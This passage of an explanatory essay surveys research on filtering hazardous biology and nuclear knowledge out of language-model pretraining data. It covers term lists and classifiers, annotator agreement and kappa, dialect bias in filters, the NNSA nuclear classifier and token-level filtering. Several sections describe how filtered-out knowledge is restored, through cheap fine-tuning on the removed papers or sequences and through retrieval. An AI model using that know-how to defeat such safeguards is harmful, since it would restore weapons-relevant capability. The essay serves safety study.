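So the experiment supports only the narrower claim that these filters left introductory biology and general knowledge largely intact. It does not show that they preserved medical knowledge closely related to the target, and the hepatitis and transplant papers among the removed samples suggest that they removed some of it. MMLU has other medical subjects, but the reported scores average them with law, history and philosophy. Separate results for virology and medical genomics would have shown how much related knowledge the filters removed, even if the team did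 not count that loss as a failure.

The size of the models also matters. A model that scores 45% on MMLU probably has little specialist medical knowledge to lose, so this experiment could easily miss damage that would show up in a stronger model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing this much data may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks do not reveal.

### Whether the knowledge was really missing

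A low score could mean that a model never learned the material, or that it learned it but doesn't reproduce it in its answers. To test this, the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the WMDP forget papers for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still scored lower than the unfiltered one. By contrast, a model treated with Circuit Breakers after training returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this fine-tuning.

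Fine-tuning on Wikitext, which has nothing to do with bioweapons, also undid much of the Circuit Breakers treatment, but it did not raise the filtered models' WMDP scores at all. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, not just suppressed. It is also the best argument for the crude label, because the term list, despite its false positives, caught enough of the relevant text to leave a lasting gap in the models' knowledge.

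The gap is in the knowledge the models retain from training. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered one. A search tool could therefore undo much of the filter's effect.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter with false information. They had a language model rewrite the forget papers so that their advanced biology was wrong, then added the rewritten papers to the annealing data. They expected WMDP scores to fall further, but the scores of filtered models often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, even though it taught them no correct facts.

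If they are right, some of the original drop may also reflect unfamiliar vocabulary. The team ruled out the simpler explanation that the filtered models had seen too few multiple-choice questions. After extra training on almost 99,000 such questions, the unfiltered model scored 45.6% and a filtered one 35.8%, so the gap remained about 10 points. But the team had first used the term list to remove hazardous biology from those questions, so the extra training probably did little to make the vocabulary more familiar.

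Even when labels are accurate, fine-tuning can restore what filtering removed. Labeling is easier for protein models because a database can record whether a protein comes from a virus. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found that removing viral proteins made models worse on viral proteins while largely preserving their performance on others, and that the effect grew with model size. Yet fine-tuning on the removed viral families restored the lost performance, with about $80 of computing time for the largest model. An attacker would need the right sequences to do this, or the right papers if the target were a filtered language model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that obtaining such text could be the main obstacle, but they did not test how much of it would be enough.

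### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen and colleagues set out to detect harmful information about weapons rather than a broad area of biology. They compared several ways of doing it:

| Method | How it labels a document | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Measures how densely the text contains names from a list | Lowest |
| FastText | Learns which words and word pairs are typical of harmful examples | Very low |
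| Fine-tuned classifier | Trains a small language model on labeled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and asks whether the text breaks them | High |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two versions of a model predict the text | High |

The last method compares how well an ordinary model and a specialized version of it predict a new document. The specialized version has either been fine-tuned on harmful documents or given examples of them in its prompt. If it predicts the new document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful examples, and the method flags it.

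The team had no documents with known labels on which to compare the methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It produced the harmless documents by answering MMLU questions on chemistry and biology. A version of the model without the usual refusals produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

The team summarized performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

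F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The term list of O'Brien and colleagues has excellent recall but poor precision, and its F1 is 0.61 on its own test set. On the synthetic documents, Anthropic's prompted classifier reached 0.96 and its fine-tuned classifier reached 0.94.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier instead. Adding the list of named entities made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names. When they added the prompted classifier as a second step, the filter failed, and models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the WMDP questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

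The prompted classifier had the best test score, but adding it ruined a filter that worked without it. Because of its cost, it presumably reviewed only what the fine-tuned classifier had flagged, so it could only return documents to the training data. The returned documents must have helped the model on WMDP enough to cancel the filter's benefit, which means the two classifiers disagreed about the documents that mattered most for the result even though their F1 scores were almost identical.

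Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, so a good score on the synthetic documents may not carry over to real ones. Harm may also be too subtle to define in a prompt, but a fine-tuned classifier can learn to recognize it from examples.

Another possibility is that the prompted classifier followed its rules correctly. The WMDP questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous facts. A classifier that carefully applied rules about weapons information might pass an article on viral vectors for gene therapy, even though the article could help a model answer those questions. The filter would then have done poorly on WMDP because the questions cover material that its rules allow. To distinguish these explanations, experts would have to read the documents on which the two classifiers disagreed. The team read samples of flagged documents and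 found that they matched the intended target, but reading flagged documents can't show what a filter missed.

Disagreements like this could do more harm when a method doesn't only delete text. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which pushes the model away from learning the flagged documents during training. If the classifier misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as usual, and suppression helps only if its effect spreads beyond the flagged set. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, the model may lose that training data and also be pushed away from its contents. *DETER* used medical knowledge as a harmless proxy and did not vary classifier quality, so it doesn't show how much such errors matter. It also points out that the best documents to suppress may differ from the best ones to remove, so a developer might need two labels.

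### What a 33% reduction means

The headline result of Chen and colleagues is that filtering reduced harmful capabilities by 33%. The accuracy of their model on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure comes from counting only the part of the score above chance:

- before filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- after filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
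- reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting chance is reasonable, because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. But it makes the result sensitive to small errors when the starting score is low. The team gives a margin of 0.4 points for each accuracy. If these margins are independent standard errors, the reduction could easily be anywhere from about 28% to 39%.

The low starting score is a bigger limitation than the margin of error. At 33.7%, the unfiltered model scored lower than someone who always picks the longest answer would, if that shortcut works as well on the rest of the exam as it does on the biology questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can reduce a small amount of measurable knowledge, but it gives little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knew the subject well.

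Calculated the same way, the reduction from O'Brien and colleagues' term list was 46% on the full set of biology questions, where accuracy fell from 52.8% to 39.9%. This doesn't show that the term list is the better filter, because the models and training data differed, and Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which none of their tests of useful abilities dropped significantly. Their threshold was 0.939, compared with 0.0105 for O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. The two classifiers' scores are not on the same scale, but the thresholds fit the teams' priorities, since Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid damaging useful abilities, while O'Brien and colleagues wanted to avoid missing text that should be removed.

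Chen and colleagues do not report how much data they removed at that threshold, so readers cannot tell whether the result required deleting a few thousand documents or a large part of the corpus. They replaced the removed data to keep the number of examples the same in the filtered and unfiltered datasets. They found that chemistry and biology suffered most when filtering became too aggressive, which suggests that the boundary was hardest to draw in those subjects.

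### The same questions at both ends

In its study, Anthropic used WMDP questions both to produce the harmful documents for testing the classifiers and to test the filtered models. It used MMLU questions on chemistry and biology to produce the harmless documents and to measure whether the models had kept harmless knowledge. The team also used the models' results on these tests to choose among three filters and to pick a threshold.

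The connection is closer still in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter searched for vocabulary from the exam's own source papers.

The results are still informative despite this overlap, which is unavoidable because any test of a filter has to cover the material the filter is supposed to remove. Chen and colleagues tested the classifiers on synthetic answers but applied them to real web documents, and the WMDP score fell only because the filter found relevant text there. The term list also had to find related documents across hundreds of millions of pages.

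The overlap does prevent a test of the label itself. If WMDP omits some skill that an attacker needs, neither its questions nor the papers behind them will help a team find documents about that skill, and the final exam will not reveal the omission. If WMDP includes harmless knowledge, removing it counts in a filter's favor. An exam that other experts wrote from a different account of what attackers need would be a better check, as would experts' judgments of a random sample of the documents that each filter kept and removed.

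Using the exam to choose the threshold probably also makes the reported trade-off look somewhat better than it would on new questions. Chen and colleagues show results for several thresholds, which helps, but they test all of them on the same exams. O'Brien and colleagues tried to limit this problem by tuning their classifier only lightly.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can ask these questions about *Deep Ignorance* because its team published their code, models and many details. Commercial developers have usually disclosed much less. Casper and colleagues note that model cards, the documents companies publish about their models, often omit how much data a filter removed and how much computation it used.

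Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that the card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, described filtering for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters that OpenAI had used before. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's own safety study of gpt-oss, published in the same month as the card, found that filtering was ineffective for this model. It is hard to tell whether the filter was too narrow or inaccurate without knowing the threshold or the share of documents removed.

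Some prominent releases in 2026 still came with little detail about data filtering. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It adds that measures against illegal content may include keyword rules and model-based classifiers, as the two research teams used. But it does not name biological weapons or any other dangerous subject as a target, and it gives no threshold, error rate or share of data removed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes improvements in the model's alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data, but also gives little detail.

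OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens. A filter that removed 8.42% of them would delete over 800 billion tokens, more than O'Brien and colleagues used to train an entire model.

Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright. Neither reason seems to rule out publishing a filter's precision on a random sample or the percentage of text it removed. Publishing detailed criteria carries another risk, since a precise description of what a filter removes could help someone collect the same material. The *Deep Ignorance* team withheld the documents it removed out of caution.

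Meta's Muse Spark allows a rare, though loose, comparison between a filtered commercial model and the research results. Meta lists training data filtering among the model's protections in *Scaling how we build test advanced AI*. According to the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which Meta published in April 2026, the model answers 88.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, close to the 88.7% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the 90.1% of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark therefore still does very well on the knowledge that both research teams tried to filter out. Meta may have removed only more dangerous material and kept ordinary virology on purpose. The filter may also have missed a lot, or a model this capable may be able to work out the answers from the biology that remained.

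## How far people agree on what is harmful

O'Brien and colleagues relied on Llama to judge which web documents were hazardous, and Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents that Claude wrote. Human readers could check such labels, but people also disagree about what is harmful, and some of their agreement is due to chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who both call most documents harmless will often agree by chance. Suppose they read the same 100 documents, each calls 10 of them harmful, and they give the same label to 90. If they had assigned their labels at random at the same rates, the probability that both would call a document harmful would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that both would call it harmless would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would still agree on about 82 documents.

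Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. If two annotators both flag the same 5 documents as harmful, and each flags another 5 that the other doesn't, they agree on only a third of the 15 documents that either considers harmful.

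In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences from the web. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46.

Kappa also depends on how common the harmful label is. If each annotator had called half of the documents harmful, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. It is therefore risky to compare kappas between a dataset of mostly harmless text and one that is half harmful.

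### Two datasets and their labels

Many harm labels still in use come from two datasets built at Peking University. The first, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), uses questions that people wrote to provoke chatbots into harmful answers. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, answered each question several times, and more than 70 crowdworkers judged the questions and answers as pairs. A pair counted as safe only if the crowdworker found no risk in any of 14 categories, which include privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. The larger release has 333,963 labels but only 99,734 distinct pairs, because about three crowdworkers labeled each pair.

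The crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. They called 55% of the pairs unsafe, so if they all used the label equally often, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.63. They agreed only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, where chance agreement would be 50%, even though the rules required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one. This is a problem for filters because developers set a threshold on a classifier score that ranks documents by how harmful they seem, and people agree on such rankings only modestly more often than chance.

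The second dataset, described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has 265,000 question-answer pairs, 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. A person can recover from minor harm without outside help. Moderate harm requires intervention by the government or professionals, and severe harm requires a national or international response. For example, possessing a little marijuana is minor, and running an international trafficking network is severe.

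The team had concluded from BeaverTails that people label inconsistently even after extensive training, so they had GPT-4 suggest and explain labels for each pair before their 28 annotators decided. Agreement ranged from 82.3%, between crowdworkers and GPT-4, to 88.2%, between the project manager and the researchers.

These figures are probably higher than independent readers would reach, because annotators who have read the same suggestion are likely to make the same mistakes. GPT-4 also inspected a fifth of the labeled data, and the team sent a batch back for relabeling if fewer than 80% of the inspected labels passed. Such checks make labels more consistent, but if GPT-4 misjudges some kind of text, they also spread that error through the labels.

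The severe level was easier to define than to predict. A classifier trained on the labels separated safe pairs from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy, but it found only 64% of the severe pairs and 47% of the minor ones. A researcher who wants to remove only severe harm would have to rely on the severity labels, which are less dependable than the labels of safe and unsafe.

Annotators could also agree perfectly on a rule that many people reject, and measuring their agreement would not reveal this. The handbook for PKU-SafeRLHF lists "inciting and organizing regional independence" as severe harm, the same level as organizing terrorist attacks on national leaders. A party that campaigns for independence has run Scotland's regional government for years.

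### The question, the answer or both

PKU-SafeRLHF includes a question about how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer suggests using an intermediary and disguising the payment, and the annotators labeled it unsafe. Another warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer, and they labeled it safe. If the annotators had judged the question alone, they would have given both answers the same label.

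Both Peking University datasets treat the question and answer as one unit, because a good answer can neutralize the risk in a bad question. This suits protective data, because a filter based only on the question would delete refusals to explain bribery along with instructions for it.

"Safe" has an unusual meaning in datasets such as BeaverTails, where almost every safe pair begins with a provocative question. A researcher who uses these pairs as ordinary text, for example as the harmless contrast in a localization study, is mostly using polite answers to questions about subjects such as crime.

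How often people agree also depends on the unit they are judging, such as a question or a response. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in several languages, ten people judged each sampled item against a stated rule. They matched the dataset's labels, which a language model had generated, 88.1% of the time for simple questions and 72.6% of the time for responses. A response leaves more to disagree about because it may refuse in one sentence and explain too much in the next.

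Even when the unit being labeled stays the same, a different rule can reverse its label. *CourtGuard* (2026) reassessed PKU-SafeRLHF examples under another set of safety rules. Most of the labels that flipped were on borderline answers that gave relevant facts in a neutral tone. The label on Bull's review of live vaccines could flip in the same way.

### Carelessness, unclear rules and different values

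With only three labels per example, it is hard to tell why people disagree. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They aimed to recruit equal numbers across age groups and racial or ethnic groups. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" marked it as unsafe. The questions covered hatred and physical danger, but also whether the chatbot promoted brands or celebrities.

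About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and the rest "unsure". Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used these ratings to study why people disagree. They listed the concepts present in each conversation, such as false claims or a chatbot changing the subject, and fitted a simple rule for each rater that predicted their labels from those concepts. They then compared each rater's rule with one fitted to experts' labels. They distinguish disagreements caused by mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguity in the policy and differences in values. These can look the same in the labels but need different remedies.

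Errors from carelessness disappear when the annotator looks again. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters, including some who worked suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label. If one of these raters marked a threatening answer as safe after two seconds, a proper second reading would probably change the label. Misunderstanding the task causes similar errors. Oesterling and colleagues found raters who marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's response. A reminder might be enough to correct this.

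Rereading does not resolve disagreements caused by an unclear rule. In some DICES conversations, the user says something offensive and the chatbot changes the subject. The experts labeled these answers safe, but some raters labeled them unsafe, apparently because the chatbot had not challenged the remark. Both groups had read the conversation correctly, but the rules did not specify whether changing the subject is good enough.

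People with different values can still disagree about what is harmful after they reread the text or get a clearer rule. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, describes a 2022 study of how annotators' beliefs affect their labels. Annotators with more racist beliefs were less inclined to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. A stricter definition of toxicity might make these annotators change their labels, but it would do so by overruling their judgment.

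It is often right for labels to preserve disagreement between annotators. Researchers who want labels to reflect more points of view usually have in mind groups whose concerns developers have ignored, but racist annotators also hold a minority view. Someone has to decide which differences in values to preserve, and they can't base that decision on agreement statistics.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement caused by unclear rules is hard to separate in practice from disagreement caused by different values, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. They report that millennial raters objected more than older raters when a chatbot responded to a claim that the Earth is flat by kindly changing the subject. The two groups may care about misinformation to different degrees or may have interpreted an incomplete rule differently.

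Comparing groups of raters can at least rule out the possibility that their disagreement is pure noise. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement within a group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. If women agree with each other at 0.30 and with men at 0.20, the index is 1.5, and a value near 1 would mean that gender makes little difference. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the paper shuffles the raters' demographic profiles many times and checks how often random groups produce a result as extreme.

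*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that safety ratings did not clearly vary by gender alone and varied little by race alone. But among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety risks than men, while among white raters, women reported more. A team that balanced its annotators by gender but never looked at gender and race together would miss this. The averages are also a poor guide to how any individual annotator will rate, and Aroyo and colleagues warn that they have not yet separated sincere differences of belief from error and poor task design.

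### What a majority vote settles

The usual response to disagreement is to collect several labels and keep the most common one. This works well when the disagreement comes from careless mistakes. The middle column below shows how often the majority label is wrong if each annotator mislabels 20% of documents at random. The last column shows how often the majority label is "harmful" for a document that 30% of people would call harmful after reading it carefully.

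| Annotators | Majority wrong through random slips | Majority records the view of the 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | 6% | 16% |
| 11 | 1% | 8% |

These figures are calculated on the assumption that annotators work independently. Taking a vote among more annotators removes accidental errors, but it also removes minority views, because a vote counts a wrong click the same way as a disagreement. When a rule is unclear, the vote selects the most popular interpretation, and the developer doesn't learn that there was another.

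In DICES, the majority vote of 104 people still disagreed with the experts on 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the experts said "unsafe", and in 4%, only the crowd did. Random mistakes should almost vanish in a vote that large, so they can't explain the gap, although inattentive raters who clicked "no" by default could explain part of it. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may know better what the rules are supposed to mean.

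Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding those rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. Their models can only learn reasons to call something unsafe, so each added rule flags more text. This would make a chatbot's answers somewhat more cautious, but it would make a pretraining filter delete more text, and there is evidence that such deletion affects some people's text more than others'.

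### Filters and minority voices

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a large collection of web text used to train language models. Its creators had removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list originally served to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to guess the dialect of each page, then calculated the share the list had removed:

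| Most likely dialect | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

In a sample of pages that the filter removed, only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned any other kind of identity. The filter's creators wanted some of these removals. Most sampled pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, but 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither.

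The dialect figures depend on a model that makes many mistakes. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers to read C4 pages that the same model had classified as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the model was least confident and 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the remaining pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% therefore partly measures how often the word list removed pages like these, and the true removal rate for African American English could be higher or lower.

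Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. That comparison used the same dialect model, so it has the same weakness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reviews a 2019 study that provides better evidence because it relied on how people described themselves instead of a dialect model. In that study, classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when the writers identified themselves as African American.

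The bias can carry over into the finished model. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested methods for making models produce less toxic text and found that they made the models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority identities. The paper attributes this to accidental patterns in the toxicity datasets. If a dialect appears mostly in examples labeled toxic, a model can learn to avoid it.

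Asking members of the affected group solves only part of the labeling problem, because people who can recognize their own dialect can still disagree about what harms its speakers. In the study by Deas and colleagues, three native speakers agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text (κ = 0.62). They agreed much less on whether it was appropriate for a language model to produce (κ = 0.19), and no better than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes (κ = −0.02).

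A recent audit by Stranisci and colleagues suggests that the problem persists. They ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails (programs that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs) on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's Llama-Guard marked as unsafe 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other two guardrails and a list of sexual vocabulary showed similar gaps. A list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often, because it contains no vocabulary associated with transgender people.

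The two students in that study would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. Filters are probably wrong less often than this on the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than to judge whether it was toxic. This is arguably a better question for a filter, because it makes the annotator consider what the model would lose.

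### Language models as judges

Human labeling is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models assign the labels. The models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, annotators checked 90 responses, each against one specific rule. The kappa was 0.76 between two people and 0.71 between a person and the model judge. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared model judges with people on whether the final answer was unsafe in 80 examples, and reports a kappa of 0.74.

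In these tests, the judges had a narrow question or a precise scale. Agreement falls when the examples are less clear. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o with human annotators and found a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), automated labels matched one human rater's labels on 35 of the 38 answers the rater considered compliant, 18 of the 21 considered refusals, and 5 of the 27 classified as "safe help".

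Across all five of the rater's categories, the automated labels were right 69% of the time, even though they failed almost completely on safe help. The same judge would have had a better average on a dataset with more obvious cases. According to *PluriHarms* (2026), safety datasets contain too many clear-cut examples. That benchmark instead covers the full range from harmless to harmful, with 100 human ratings for each prompt. Good agreement on most existing datasets is therefore weak evidence about borderline documents, which are the ones a filter's threshold has to divide.

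Model judges also disagree with each other. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. Disagreement was much greater in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a safety patch for language models. Three judges labeled each of 275,966 responses as a refusal or as compliance, and all three agreed on only 22.4%. One pair agreed on only 36.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so those two must have applied systematically different criteria. For some models, using a single judge instead of the majority vote changed whether the patch appeared to make the model safer or less safe, even though the responses were identical.

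### Labels that outsiders cannot inspect

Most people cannot judge which details about nuclear weapons are dangerous, and those who can may not be allowed to explain. Anthropic therefore built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier sorts conversations with Claude rather than training documents, but it depends on the same kind of label.

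NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list to be shareable without revealing classified information. Because Anthropic could not share users' conversations, it generated hundreds of artificial prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, then Anthropic made adjustments and repeated the process.

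The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Every error was a missed worrying prompt, so about 73% of the test prompts were worrying (3.8 / 5.2). In real use, nuclear conversations of any kind are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are worrying and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, an error rate that a test with a few hundred prompts could easily miss. It would catch about 95 worrying conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

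The classifier raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

Few people think a chatbot should help build a nuclear weapon, so differences in values matter less here than they do for offensive language. The main question is which facts would help someone build one, and physicists can answer that better than crowdworkers can. However, Anthropic's account omits the indicators and the test prompts, and it does not report how often two NNSA experts, working separately, would give the same conversation the same label. The agency has good reason to keep the indicators secret, but it could probably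 publish an agreement score, such as kappa, safely.

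## Documents, tokens and the cost of wrong labels

Some labels will be wrong, whether people or language models assign them. How much that matters depends partly on how much text each label covers. O'Brien and colleagues labeled whole documents, so one suspicious passage could lead them to discard a long, otherwise harmless article, and any dangerous passage in a document they kept was included in the training data.

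In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford labeled individual tokens rather than whole documents. Part of their reason was that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French despite being trained on English documents, apparently from short French phrases quoted in them. To keep French out, a document filter would have to delete every English page containing such a phrase, while a token filter could delete just the phrases.

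### How a token gets its label

Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Their definition of medicine mostly follows the topics of three sets of exam questions. It includes diagnosis, drugs, virology and medical genetics, but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy.

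Labeled documents are easy to find or generate, but text with a label on every token is rare. Rathi and Radford labeled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features respond to a recognizable subject. The autoencoder came from earlier research on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and had about 16,000 features. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and a second used the description to decide whether the feature was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones. Some covered general references to health, while others were as specific as research on a single drug.

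A token counts as medical if at least two of these features fire on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. One feature would not be enough, because some descriptions are wrong and the general health features also fire on biochemistry. The label then spreads to any neighboring token on which at least one medical feature is active, and the program repeats this step until nothing changes. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" might pass the first test, and the spreading step is meant to add "insert" and "the". Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results.

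Running Gemma over a whole pretraining corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a smaller classifier to imitate the labels, using 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. Reading right to left helps because later words may show that "virus" refers to a computer virus. This classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on web documents. ModernBERT-Large, the model behind O'Brien and colleagues' filter, reached 0.81 when Rathi and Radford trained the same kind of simple classifier on top of it.

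Developers can use token labels to mask the loss or to remove tokens. Loss masking leaves the text intact but ignores the medical tokens when calculating the loss, so the model receives "catheter" as input but is never trained to predict it. Removal replaces the token with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words by using them to predict the harmless words that follow. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

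### What the smaller unit gains

Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model, trained with a computing budget C, reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with a smaller budget C₀. Then

slowdown = C / C₀

The largest models trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

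The 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30. The models span about two orders of magnitude in training compute, but 7,000 is nearly four orders. The figure presumably comes from extrapolating the unfiltered models' trend far below the smallest model in the study, so it is safer to read it as "very large".

The difference also appears in the models' written answers. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described contaminated food. The model trained on filtered documents still connected botulism with food, but gave *Salmonella* and other unrelated bacteria as the cause. A model trained with token masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media contribute to botulism, and one trained with token removal described the disease as a kind of cell division. On two medical exams, all the filtered models scored near chance, so the exams show little difference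 between the methods.

Because a filter can seem stronger just by deleting more, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did. It was also harder to undo. In the largest models, an attacker fine-tuning on medical text needed about twice as much of it to reverse token masking as to reverse document filtering, and nearly nine times as much to reverse token removal. Filtering has to start early, though, because leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made it roughly ten times less effective.

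*DETER*, by a separate group, repeated part of the comparison with the same medical proxy. For its largest models, which have about a billion parameters, both filters removed 20% of the tokens. The table gives the increase in loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model, and the amount of medical text needed to undo each filter.

| Filter | Increase in loss, medicine | Increase in loss, biology | Tokens needed to undo |
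|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Tokens (removal) | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |

Token filtering did 2.4 times as much damage to medicine as document filtering, but also 2.3 times as much to biology. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the table contains only one setting for each filter. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter's 3.04 on medicine might well have damaged biology more. But a developer who switches from documents to tokens and keeps deleting the same amount of text should expect more damage to neighboring subjects.

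### Why the better score belonged to the worse filter

Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 than their token classifier (0.94 versus 0.89), yet it made a much worse filter. The two scores measure different things because the document classifier was scored against Claude Sonnet 4's labels for whole documents, and the token classifier against the sparse autoencoder's labels for individual tokens. When the document classifier flags a medical article, that counts as fully correct even if much of the article is about something else.

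Much of it usually was. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and the sparse autoencoder labeled only half of the tokens in them as medical. Judged by tokens, then, the document filter had a precision of about 50%. Even if it had caught every medical token in the corpus, its F1 would have been

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

The real figure must be lower, because many medical tokens are in documents that the filter kept. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

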